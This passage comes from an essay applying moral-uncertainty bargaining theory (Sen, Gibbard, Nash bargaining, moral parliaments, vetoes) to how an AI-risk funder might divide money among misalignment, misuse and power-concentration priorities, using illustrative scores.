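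Better information solves some cases of this type. In another of the paper's examples, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. On one theory, all the animals count equally, so it is better to block the canaries' shaft to keep the water out. On the other, a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe, so it is better to block the giraffes' shaft. If each theory's delegate used half the bricks on its preferred shaft, debris would wash into both and all the animals would die. Delegates who knew each other's plans would not do this, because each would see that insisting led to the worst result on its own view. But in Procreation, each side can know exactly what the other will do and still have a good reason to go ahead, so the two sides need an agreement that both will keep.

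Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should give everything to bed nets. They note that the philosopher Toby Ord reached the same conclusion about real people with different moral views, who can both gain by coordinating what they do, which he calls "moral trade".

### Three AI risk buckets and their default outcome

Kaczmarek and colleagues do not discuss AI risk, but the disputes over mergers and access to models have a similar structure. For simplicity, suppose now that the illustrative funder has $90 million and equal credence in the three priorities, so each bucket gets $30 million. The table shows the value, under each bucket's worldview, of putting the whole budget into each of five projects, with spending nothing set at zero.

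| Project | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single supervised AI project | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Access limits | 1 | 10 | −5 |
| Wide release of models | −8 | −9 | 10 |
| Joint outside inspection of laboratories | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Whistleblower protection | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first three projects are campaigns for policies the buckets disagree on: merging the leading AI projects under supervision, limiting who can use the strongest models, and distributing those models as widely as possible. Joint inspection would send independent experts into AI companies to look for misaligned models, weak safeguards and signs that someone had made a model secretly loyal to themselves. Whistleblower protection would help employees report abuses of power.

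The numbers are invented and represent each bucket's beliefs, which may be wrong. A misalignment team that shared Forethought's doubts about a merger and thought published models helped alignment research would move its 10 for the merger and its −8 for publishing models closer to zero. Each column has its own scale, so numbers can only be compared within a column. The three 5s for inspection don't mean that it does the same amount of good for each bucket.

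The values are linear in spending, so a third of the budget buys a third of the effect. This may seem odd for a merger, which is an indivisible choice, but money for research and advocacy can change the probability of a merger by degrees. If each bucket funds its favourite, the results are:

- Misalignment: (10 + 1 − 8) ÷ 3 = 1
- Misuse: (2 + 10 − 9) ÷ 3 = 1
- Power concentration: (−8 − 5 + 10) ÷ 3 = −1

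This is the default outcome, the result if the buckets reach no agreement. By the power concentration bucket's values, it is worse than the funder spending nothing, even though a third of the money went to that bucket's first choice. If all three buckets funded joint inspection instead, each would get 5. That would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one bucket better off by its own values and none worse off.

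No bucket will switch to inspection on its own. A bucket's $30 million adds 3.33 by its own values when spent on its favourite intervention and 1.67 when spent on inspection, so switching loses it 1.67 whatever the others do. Switching alone would take the misalignment or misuse bucket from 1 to −0.67. It would take the power concentration bucket from −1 to −2.67, or to −3 if that bucket chose whistleblower protection instead.

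An informal promise to switch together would be fragile for the same reason. Once the other two buckets were paying for inspection, the misalignment bucket could go back to the single project and get 6.67 instead of 5. But a deal need not include all three buckets. If the misalignment and power concentration buckets switch while the misuse bucket keeps campaigning for access limits, they get 3.67 and 1.67, which is better for both than the default. If the misalignment and misuse buckets switch without the power concentration bucket, they get only 0.67 and 0.33, which is worse for both than the default. Both consider wide release so damaging that they gain little from an agreement unless it stops the power concentration bucket from campaigning for it.

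This result does not depend on equal shares. If the illustrative funder divided its money 50, 30 and 20 per cent, as in the earlier version, the default would be 3.7 for misalignment, 2.2 for misuse and −3.5 for power concentration, and all three would still prefer inspection. Nor does the result depend on the side effects. Without them each bucket would get 3.33 by default, still less than the 5 it would get from inspection, which serves all three priorities at once. The side effects make the default much worse, so a much wider range of shared projects would improve on it.

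The assumption of linear returns is more doubtful. Kaczmarek and colleagues justify it for Jane because her savings are small compared with what the world spends on fertility, contraception and malaria. A funder's $90 million for AI risk is not small compared with spending in that field. With diminishing returns, the last dollar for a favourite project might do less good than the first dollar for inspection, and each bucket would then pay for some inspection without any agreement. The linear model could also understate the problem, since money spent on access limits achieves very little for a model whose weights are already public.

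### Sen's theorem and Gibbard's reply

Autonomy can conflict with unanimous preferences in far more general conditions than these. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in 1970. Sen, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that no method of collective choice can always satisfy three modest conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works whatever preferences people happen to have.
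- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the method ranks it higher.
- **Minimal liberty:** at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options.

Sen's own example is about a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more than the book. His last choice is that nobody reads it.

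Each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book. The lewd man's right makes "the lewd man reads it" better than "nobody reads it", and the prude's right makes "nobody reads it" better than "the prude reads it". But both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the lewd man reads it", so by the Pareto principle the prude reading it is better. Each of the three options is therefore worse than one of the others.

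Sen wrote about people's rights, but his reasoning also applies to buckets if each has the final say over its own share. The illustrative example contains a similar circle. Suppose all three buckets start by funding inspection, and then one bucket at a time uses its autonomy.

| Change in spending | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fund inspection | 5 | 5 | 5 |
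| Misalignment switches to the single project | 6.67 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Misuse switches to access limits | 5.33 | 5.67 | −2.67 |
| Power concentration switches to wide release | 1 | 1 | −1 |

At every step, the bucket that changes its spending gains by its own values, and autonomy entitles it to make the change. But all three buckets prefer the first row to the last, so by the Pareto principle they should return to the first row, where they started.

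Describing people's options more carefully is not guaranteed to remove the paradox, though some people hoped it would. Mapping Ignorance, a science site, reports a later proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights and the Pareto principle can still conflict if each person understands the same events differently. This matters for AI risk projects, where one team sees a merger as a way to avoid a race and another sees it as a monopoly.

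Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't be a universal rule. He thought that society should sometimes refuse an improvement that everyone wants if it rests on illiberal preferences, such as the wish to control what someone else reads (Chang 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*). Robert Nozick went further and argued that rights always come first, and that collective choice can only settle what is left open after people exercise their rights.

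This defence of rights is much weaker for buckets than for people. The prude's objection to the lewd man's reading is meddling, because what the lewd man reads is his own business. If the misuse bucket objects to a campaign for wide release, it does so because it thinks the campaign will help terrorists. The funder created the bucket out of the same concern that now makes it object to other buckets' projects.

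One could therefore say that autonomy doesn't apply when a bucket's project affects the others. Two of Sen's critics, Hillinger and Lapham, took a similar view of liberty, arguing that there is no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choices affect other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called the resulting principle an "empty box", because it protects a person's freedom only as long as nobody objects. Bucket autonomy limited in this way would likewise protect none of the three favourites in the illustrative example, because each has a negative score from at least one other bucket.

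The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen in 1974 by keeping the rights but letting people give them up. If the prude and the lewd man would both rather have the prude read the book instead of the lewd man, they can agree to that. Gibbard thought it might be paternalistic to stop them. Similarly, Russell Hardin counted the right to make contracts among the most important liberal rights, and Brian Barry thought a person's protected sphere should keep out unwanted interference without preventing trade.

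Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, also sets out Gibbard's formal rule for when a right lapses. Suppose a person has a right to choose *x* over *y*. The right lapses if, after the person insists on *x*, the others could use their own rights or a unanimous preference to move to a third outcome that the person likes no better than *y*. In the example, the misalignment bucket has a right to choose the single project over inspection. If it used that right, the other two could respond with their own favourites, and it would end up with 1 instead of 5, so its right lapses. The other buckets' rights lapse for the same reason, and all three can then fund inspection.

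One of Sen's objections to Gibbard's solution was that personal rights always give way to the Pareto principle when the two conflict. Chang answers that a right gives way only when its holder would rather have something else, so respecting the holder's choices means allowing the trade. This is convincing for buckets, since a bucket that funds inspection in return for 5 instead of 1 has lost nothing it cares about.

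Sen also pointed out that the contract would be hard to enforce, because the lewd man can't make sure that the prude really reads the book. Chang treats this as a practical problem that doesn't affect whether the trade would be good, but a funder has to care about practical problems. A funder can enforce an agreement more easily than Sen's two readers can, because it controls the money. It can hold back all three shares until every bucket has signed, and then pay for inspection in one grant. Independent donors who made the same agreement would have to trust each other.

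The rule also gives people an incentive to misstate their preferences, as Karni shows with an example adapted from Gibbard. Edwin would most like to stay single, then to marry Angelina, and last of all for her to marry the judge. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge. If both are honest, they stay single. But if Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin's right to stay single lapses and he marries her. He could respond by pretending that he would rather lose her to the judge than marry her himself. She will then marry the judge unless she drops her pretence. Karni writes that whether the result is just depends on what one thinks of choices that rest on "threats, counter-threats, and cheating".

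AI risk teams could bluff in the same way. A power concentration team that privately doubted the value of wide release could announce a large campaign for it, so that the other buckets would offer more to stop it. The danger is greatest when separate teams of specialists report their own scores. One person imagining a negotiation between moral theories can't easily deceive herself about which options are better under each theory.

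Karni also proves that the result of Gibbard's rule can depend on an option that nobody chooses. After Angelina's bluff, Edwin marries her if the judge is available but stays single if the judge leaves town. Whoever draws up a funder's list of possible projects could therefore influence the outcome by including a threatening one.

### Autonomy as a starting entitlement

Kaczmarek and colleagues keep autonomy as a starting point, even though it can leave every bucket worse off. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, each moral theory gets a share of the money proportional to the decision-maker's credence in it. A theory's representative can spend its share alone or make contracts with others, and will sign a contract only if it prefers the result to the default. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a formula called the Nash bargaining solution to choose among the possible contracts. When no contract would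 benefit everyone involved, as with deworming and soup kitchens, Moral Marketplace Theory recommends a proportional split.

The entitlement lets each bucket refuse any deal that it thinks would leave it worse off than acting alone. In the example, the misalignment and misuse buckets can refuse any deal they score below 1, and the power concentration bucket can refuse any deal it scores below −1. The funder doesn't have to decide which bucket is right or put their values on a common scale. If a bucket multiplied all its scores by ten, its ranking of the deals would not change.

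Some of the original reasons for using buckets also support the entitlement. Specialists still know their own grants better than the funder does. And people who agreed behind a veil of ignorance to share their money would have no reason to insist on spending their shares in ways that cancel out. They would presumably want each party to have a right to its share and to be free to trade that right.

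The entitlement's main weakness is that it lets a bucket count harmful projects as part of what it owns. Kaczmarek and colleagues base their theory on markets with well-defined property rights, but property rights have limits. A factory owner usually may not poison a neighbour's well, and a court might order the owner to stop without the neighbour paying anything. In the illustrative example, the power concentration bucket starts at −1 because of how the other two spend their money. If bargaining begins there, the bucket must use some of its bargaining power to undo harm it never agreed to. A different default, such as the funder spending nothing, would start all three buckets at zero.

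Starting from the default is also risky because negotiations can fail. The buckets might disagree about how to divide the gains, or run out of time before a government decides on a merger. They would then get 1, 1 and −1, even though all three prefer inspection. People might accept such a loss to keep their liberty, but a bucket is an arrangement the funder made for its own purposes, so overriding it need not wrong anyone unless the funder has promised its staff or donors that the bucket would be independent.

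A funder could keep the entitlement but limit the harm it allows. Suppose that, in the illustrative example, no bucket may fund a project that another bucket scores below −6. This rules out the single project and wide release. The misalignment and power concentration buckets then fund inspection, their next choice, while the misuse bucket still funds access limits. The results are 3.67 for misalignment, 6.67 for misuse and 1.67 for power concentration. All three buckets do better than under full autonomy, without any bargaining.

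But to choose the limit, the funder has to judge how much harm on one bucket's scale matches a given harm on another's, which is the kind of comparison it had hoped to avoid by using buckets. The choice of limit also has large effects on who gains. The misuse bucket does so well because its favourite intervention scores −5 with the power concentration bucket, just inside the limit. The misuse bucket gains 5.67 over the default, more than the 3.33 that its own $30 million adds.

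## Bargaining in a moral parliament

All three bucket teams in the illustrative example prefer joint inspection to the default, but they still need a procedure for agreeing on it. Philosophers who write about people torn between moral theories, like Jane, imagine delegates for each theory and ask what the delegates would agree on. A funder could use the same procedures with its bucket teams as the delegates.

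### Delegates and votes

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009), a blog post about work Bostrom was doing with Toby Ord, describes an imaginary parliament for someone unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides. Delegates from a theory with few seats can still win on the questions they care about most by giving way on others. In Bostrom's example, someone who gives egoism a probability of 90 per cent and total utilitarianism 10 per cent would live mostly for themselves but might donate part of their income to research on existential risks. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and did not think it was exactly correct.

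Under an ordinary majority vote, delegates for a theory with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore everyone else and would have no need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the parliament chooses at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to act on a less popular option drawn by chance.

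In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) call the random rule "proportional chances voting" and recommend that delegates negotiate as if it were in force. Under this rule, even a small party's votes could give an option that others dread a chance of being chosen, so large parties have a reason to offer the small party something better.

In the version of the illustrative example with unequal credences, the trick gives the largest group a reason to negotiate. Misalignment has 50 delegates, misuse 30 and power concentration 20. If the most votes win and everyone backs their favourite, the single supervised project wins. The misalignment delegates score that outcome at 10, so they have no reason to negotiate. If they believe the random draw will decide, they expect only 3.7, so joint inspection, which they score at 5, becomes attractive.

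A thought experiment can stipulate that delegates don't know they are being deceived about the lottery, but Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would see through the deception over time. A funder's staff would too. The funder could hold a real lottery and accept some chance of spending its whole budget on the wide release of models, or it could tell the misalignment team the truth and remove much of the team's incentive to compromise.

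People using the parliamentary model also have to guess what the delegates would agree on. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare and want the pie. Thirty care about vertebrates but not clams, ten care about all animals, and twenty object only to pork. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it. But half the delegates find the linguine permissible and only ten strongly object to it, so someone else could reasonably predict the linguine. A funder therefore can't rely on this method to predict a deal over $90 million.

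### The Nash bargaining solution

A formula can replace the guesswork. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, took one from John Nash, who published it in 1950 as a theory of bargaining between people. Kaczmarek and colleagues later adopted it for their Moral Marketplace Theory, which gives each view money instead of seats in a parliament. Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

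- Scale invariance: if one party multiplies all its scores by the same positive number, or adds the same amount to each, the agreement stays the same.
- Pareto optimality: no other available option is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Symmetry: parties with identical scores and identical defaults do equally well out of the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

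To find the solution, take each possible agreement, work out how much each party gains over the default, and multiply the gains together. The agreement with the largest product wins. For three buckets, the product is:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × (*u*₃ − *d*₃)

Here *u* is a bucket's score for the agreement and *d* is its score for the default. An agreement counts only if every bucket scores it at least as high as the default.

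Other things being equal, the formula favours even gains. If one deal gives two parties 4 each and another gives them 2 and 6, the first has the higher product, 16 to 12. The result depends only on proportional changes in each party's gain, so it doesn't require comparing one party's points with the other's, which the buckets were supposed to avoid. Moving from the second deal to the first doubles one party's gain and cuts the other's by a third, whatever units they use.

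The fourth axiom is open to dispute. If a new option raises the most that one party could hope for, that party might reasonably expect a better deal, even if nobody would choose the new option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention this objection and note that Kalai and Smorodinsky's rival formula replaces the axiom with another.

In the illustrative example with equal shares, joint inspection raises the buckets from 1, 1 and −1 to 5 each, so the gains are 4, 4 and 6 and their product is 96. To check whether a mixture of projects could do better, one can take each project, divide each bucket's gain from it by that bucket's gain from inspection, and add the three ratios.

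| Whole budget spent on | Gains over the default | Divided by inspection's gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inspection | 4, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Access limits | 0, 9, −4 | 0, 2.25, −0.67 | 1.58 |
| Single supervised project | 9, 1, −7 | 2.25, 0.25, −1.17 | 1.33 |
| Whistleblower protection | −1, −1, 5 | −0.25, −0.25, 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Wide release of models | −9, −10, 11 | −2.25, −2.5, 1.83 | −2.92 |

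The total for a mixture is a weighted average of the totals in the last column, so it falls below 3 as soon as any money leaves inspection. Three positive numbers that add up to less than 3 have a product below 1, so the gains from any mixture have a product below 96. For example, if the buckets moved a tenth of the money from inspection to access limits, the gains would be 3.6, 4.5 and 5, and their product would drop to 81.

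Credences can enter the formula in two ways. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each party's gain to the power of its credence, which gives more credible views more influence. In one of their examples, each of two theories scores its own favourite option 1, the other's favourite 0 and a third option 0.7. Starting from a default of zero, the formula picks the third option as long as each theory has a credence between 30 and 70 per cent. Moral Marketplace Theory omits the exponents and instead uses credence to set how much money each view owns, which determines what happens by default.

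Ownership can help a large bucket considerably. If the illustrative funder gives 50 per cent of its money to misalignment, 30 to misuse and 20 to power concentration, their default scores are 3.7, 2.2 and −3.5. The misalignment bucket would gain only 1.3 from joint inspection, while power concentration would gain 8.5. The formula puts about 8 per cent of the budget into the campaign for a single project and the rest into inspection, which gives misalignment a score of about 5.4, misuse 4.8 and power concentration 3.9. The misalignment bucket gets this concession because it would lose least if bargaining failed.

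Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object more generally that the formula can't distinguish between splitting a budget and drawing lots for all of it, because it uses each party's expected score. They imagine James, who is unsure whether to fund work on poverty or animal welfare and feels drawn to giving some money to each. If returns are linear, Nash's formula can justify the split, but it rates tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner just as highly. They doubt that people who want to split the money would accept the coin toss. A funder would also have practical reasons to refuse it, since two of its three teams would have nothing to spend.

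In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one way of averaging the theories' scores, weighted by credence. In the version they published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they call bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

Moral Marketplace Theory is also lenient towards a party that has nothing to gain from bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who could spend his savings on his dream car or on saving a child's life. His common-sense morality permits either, while a stricter theory, in which he has less credence, requires him to give. The common-sense representative would not benefit from a contract with the stricter one, so George may spend that representative's share on the car. This is appealing for a person's private savings, but much less so if a misalignment team has two equally good versions of a technique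 and is free to publish the one that helps criminals more. A funder could require its teams to choose the safer version whenever it serves their goals equally well.

### The choice of default

In *Wheeling and dealing*, an early version of the marketplace idea, Plant (2022) points out that a bargain inside one person's head is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accordingly treat this default as a free choice and look for one that makes the formula give sensible answers. They consider doing nothing, giving each view the score of its own worst option, and letting a "random dictator" decide, with each view's chance of being picked equal to its credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer proportional spending as the default because it matches the idea that each view owns its share.

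A funder's bucket teams can fail to agree, and the funder has to announce in advance what it will do if they do. The table shows how much the buckets in the illustrative example gain from joint inspection under each rule, with equal credences.

| Default | Default scores | Gains from joint inspection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional spending | 1, 1, −1 | 4, 4, 6 | 96 |
| Random dictator | 1, 1, −1 | 4, 4, 6 | 96 |
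| Doing nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 125 |
| Each bucket's worst option | −8, −9, −8 | 13, 14, 13 | 2,366 |

The first two rows match only because the example assumes linear returns. With diminishing returns, giving three campaigns $30 million each would achieve more than giving each a one-in-three chance of $90 million. The products in different rows are calculated from different starting points, so a larger product does not indicate a better deal. Joint inspection beats every other project and mixture in all four rows.

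The default matters more when there are several good compromises. Suppose experts could also run a narrower inspection, which looks for misaligned models and weak safeguards but not secret loyalties, and it scores 6 for misalignment, 6 for misuse and 3 for power concentration. If bargaining starts from doing nothing, the formula still spends everything on joint inspection and each bucket gets 5. If it starts from proportional spending, the formula puts $60 million into the narrower inspection and only $30 million into the joint one, so misalignment and misuse get 5.67 each and power concentration gets 3.67.

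The power concentration bucket therefore loses 1.33 points because the other two could have funded campaigns that harm it. It has more to lose if bargaining breaks down, so it cannot hold out for the inspection it prefers. Spending nothing therefore seems a fairer default, but the teams may not believe that a funder with $90 million to give away would leave it unspent. That default is also slightly worse for the misalignment and misuse buckets than proportional spending.

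Starting the bargaining from each view's worst option has a stranger problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who has four applications and divides his credence between a theory on which all sentient animals count and one on which only humans do.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
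| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat application can change the decision, even though nobody would fund the experiments and their presence shouldn't matter. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories. Without the rat application, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and disease eradication wins with gains of 5 and 9 over those scores. With it, the worst score on the first theory falls to −50. Cash then has gains of 60 and 10, a product of 600, and eradication has gains of 65 and 9, a product of 585, so the money goes to cash instead.

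Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest a repair. When looking for each theory's worst score, Abdullah can ignore any option that another option beats on one theory without losing on the other. This removes the rat experiments and restores the original result.

A view with hardly any credence can even decide the outcome if the default is bad enough. Suppose a view with 99 per cent credence would lose 1 point by giving way to a rival, but a further 1,000 if the talks failed. The rival, with 1 per cent credence, would be no worse off if the talks failed than if it gave way. The version of the formula with credences as exponents then gives the rival everything it wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard bargaining as only somewhat resistant to fanaticism, the problem of a view with tiny credence controlling a decision because the stakes are enormous on that view. A bucket also benefits if the default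 it would bring about is bad for the others, which gives it an incentive to make threats.

### Yes-or-no decisions

For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues use lottery tickets. Each theory's representative has a probability of winning equal to the credence in that theory, and the winner makes the whole decision. Before the draw, the representatives can sign contracts about what they will do if they win.

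In the flooded mine, the lottery gives each theory an even chance of blocking the shaft it prefers. The lottery is worth 15 on average if all the animals count equally, and 7.5 if a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. If nobody blocks either shaft, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive, which is worth 18 and 9 by the example's rules, although the paper's table lists 16 and 8. Either set of figures is better than the lottery for both theories, so the representatives agree beforehand that whoever wins will leave the shafts alone.

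The representatives can't make such a contract in the paper's version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill two strangers, and the only way to stop it is to push George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. Suppose you have 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. One representative wants to maximise the chance of a push and the other wants to minimise it, so they have nothing to trade. The lottery then gives George a 10 per cent chance of dying. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

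Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore offer a second version without the randomness. The representatives still bargain as if an option would be drawn at random, but if their contracts leave anything to chance, the decision-maker takes whichever option was most likely to win. George is then safe. They do not choose between the two versions.

Suppose the illustrative funder has to support or oppose a bill to merge the leading AI projects. Using the scores from the earlier table, supporting the bill gives misalignment 10, misuse 2 and power concentration −8, while opposing it gives each bucket 0. With equal credences, two of the three lottery tickets belong to buckets that favour the merger, so the lottery is worth 6.67 to misalignment, 1.33 to misuse and −5.33 to power concentration. Any change in the odds would leave at least one bucket worse off, so there is no contract that all three would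 sign. Without randomising, the funder supports the bill, and power concentration gets −8.

This is close to an ordinary majority vote. The misuse bucket has the deciding vote even though it has little at stake in the merger, which it scores at 2, compared with 10 for access limits. The merger is the worst project on the list for the power concentration bucket.

The lottery gives a better result if the teams representing the buckets can find a third option, such as Forethought's design in which a central project shares its models with private companies. Suppose the teams score this at 8, 3 and −2. All three prefer it to the lottery, by 1.33, 1.67 and 3.33 points, and would commit to it before the draw. But they have to believe that the funder will follow the draw. A misalignment team that expected the funder to follow the majority instead could hold out for the full merger, which it scores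 at 10.

Plant suggests that delegates in a moral parliament can also take turns getting their way. Suppose you would like some meat, and you have 40 per cent credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60 per cent that it is fine. Delegates who think it is fine could overrule the others, but they would get no cooperation later, when they wanted something badly. They do better to accept a salad now and ask for a concession another day. This works for dinners because there will be many more of them. But if the power concentration bucket is right, a merger could permanently settle who holds power, and a promise of cooperation afterwards would be worth very little.

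### Separate grants or a whole strategy

The result of a negotiation also depends on how many decisions it covers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with the example of Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. Each cell gives the utilitarian score first, then the common-sense score.

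| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny makes the choices one at a time, the theories favor opposite options each time and the formula's answer is to toss a coin. Two coin tosses have an expected value of 0 under both theories. If she considers the choices together, each theory can concede the choice to which it gives less weight. She then lets the two people die and funds the work on extinction, which has a value of 9 under each theory.

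Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In principle, Jenny should bargain over every decision she will ever make, but nobody can do that, so she has to choose which decisions to include. They think any choice would be arbitrary. The arbitrariness would matter less if the formula's recommendations stayed roughly the same whichever decisions she included, but the coin tosses show that they do not.

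A funder that made its AI decisions separately could lose in the same way. For simplicity, this example leaves out the misalignment bucket and gives misuse and power concentration equal credence. The two buckets must decide whether to support the merger and whether to support access limits. Misuse scores supporting the merger at 2 and supporting access limits at 10, while power concentration scores them at −8 and −5. Deciding each by a separate coin toss has an expected value of 6 for misuse and −6.5 for power concentration. If the buckets negotiate over both decisions at once, they can agree to oppose the merger and support access limits, which gives them 10 and −5. This is the only one of the four combinations that both prefer to the coin tosses. Power concentration still ends up below zero because its default in the bargaining, the coin tosses, was even worse.

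Kaczmarek and colleagues reply to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt with "decisionism", the rule that a person's options are the plans they are capable of deciding on at the time. No human can decide now on a plan for every situation in the rest of their life, so the rule excludes the largest possible negotiation. But almost anyone could decide on one of Jenny's four combinations, so she should consider her two choices together. The scope of the negotiation is therefore no longer arbitrary, at least in her case.

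Decisionism is harder to apply to an organisation. A board can decide on a single grant, a year's spending or a five-year strategy. The rule seems to favour the largest plan the board can really understand. But the people who write the board's agenda help determine what it can decide on at a given meeting, and they could prevent the trade by putting the merger and access limits on different agendas. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what exactly it means to be able to decide on something, and say they are only cautiously optimistic about the rule.

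Plant is less worried by the problem. He imagines a student with 40 per cent credence that existential risk is the priority and 60 per cent that poverty is, who is choosing a career and where to donate. If the student split both in proportion to their credences, they would spend part of their working life in each field and probably succeed in neither. They might do better to specialise in one career and give more of their money to the other cause. Plant concludes that planning is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts, and does not count the difficulty against bargaining in particular.

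Newberry and Ord see a dilemma in how much the parliament should decide at once. If it deals with narrow questions separately, it can make a series of decisions that every theory considers worse than another series it could have made. Its votes can also form a cycle. With three equally credible theories, two-thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A. The illustrative example avoids such a cycle because at least two of the three buckets prefer joint inspection to each of the other projects. But if the parliament tries to settle everything at once, the problem becomes too complex to solve. Newberry and Ord recommend common sense, which means calling on the parliament for decisions with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options.

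An AI risk funder should bargain over a set of decisions larger than a single grant but smaller than a lifetime's worth. The campaigns for a merger, access limits and wide release should be part of the same negotiation, because each bucket cares much more about some of them than others and could give way on the rest. Specialists can decide on a grant for a technical study that helps one bucket and doesn't affect the others, since negotiating over it would take time without creating anything to trade. The funder should choose which grants to negotiate by their side effects on other buckets more than by their size. A cheap study of a new steering technique may matter more to the misuse bucket than an expensive laboratory would.

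An agreement on this scale also needs a time limit or some conditions. Access to a new model can widen within days, as it did with Astra, and a bucket that had agreed to stop campaigning for wide release might then find that its side of the bargain was worth much more or much less. The buckets can agree in advance that any of a few likely events, such as the publication of a frontier model's weights or the introduction of a merger bill, will reopen the talks.

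## Mutual vetoes

When buckets bargain from proportional spending, each can fall back on funding its own favourite intervention, however much that harms the others. A mutual veto removes this fallback by letting any bucket block a project it judges harmful. For example, if the misuse bucket wants to campaign for access limits, it first has to win the consent of the power concentration bucket, which would otherwise have to persuade or pay it to stop.

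### Three kinds of veto

An absolute veto lets a bucket block any project it scores even slightly below zero. A threshold veto lets a bucket block only projects it considers more harmful than an agreed level. A credence-backed veto works only if the objecting buckets together hold a minimum share of the funder's credence, such as half.

In the illustrative example, if each bucket has an absolute veto, the power concentration bucket blocks the single supervised project and access limits, which it scores at −8 and −5. The other two block wide release, which they score at −8 and −9. This leaves only joint inspection and whistleblower protection. All three buckets prefer inspection to whistleblower protection, so each funds it and gets 5 without any negotiation.

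This good result depends on having a project that all three buckets value. Suppose AI companies refuse to admit inspectors, so joint inspection is unavailable too. The power concentration bucket spends its $30 million on whistleblower protection and gets 1.33. The other two score that project at 0, so they leave their $60 million unspent. The scores change from 1, 1, −1 under autonomy to 0, 0, 1.33 under the veto. Power concentration gains 2.33 points and the others lose 1 each, so the veto is not a Pareto improvement.

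The weaker vetoes give different results. Each cell lists the scores for misalignment, misuse and power concentration, in that order.

| Rule | Joint inspection available | Joint inspection unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| Absolute veto | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 1.33 |
| Veto on projects scored below −6 | 3.67, 6.67, 1.67 | 0.67, 6.67, −2 |
| Veto that needs half of the credence | 5.33, 5.67, −2.67 | 3.67, 4, −3 |

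A weak veto can leave the power concentration bucket worse off than no veto. With a threshold of −6 and no inspection, the misalignment bucket can't fund the single project, so it moves its money to the campaign for access limits, which it scores as slightly positive. This doubles the funding for a campaign that the power concentration bucket scores at −5.

The credence-backed veto is even worse for power concentration. With equal credences, no bucket can block anything alone. Misalignment and misuse can together block wide release, but power concentration can't block either of their campaigns. Lowering the minimum credence for a veto to 15 per cent would avoid this, because each bucket could then veto alone, even with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

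### External costs and decision costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed when people should want a veto (the chapter is on Econlib as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*). They imagine someone choosing the rule a group will use for its future decisions. This person expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm that other people's decisions will do to that person. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good agreements the group never reaches.

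External costs are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. In one of Buchanan and Tullock's examples, anyone in a town can order repairs to their own street at all taxpayers' expense, so the town spends too much on roads. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when the decision must be unanimous.

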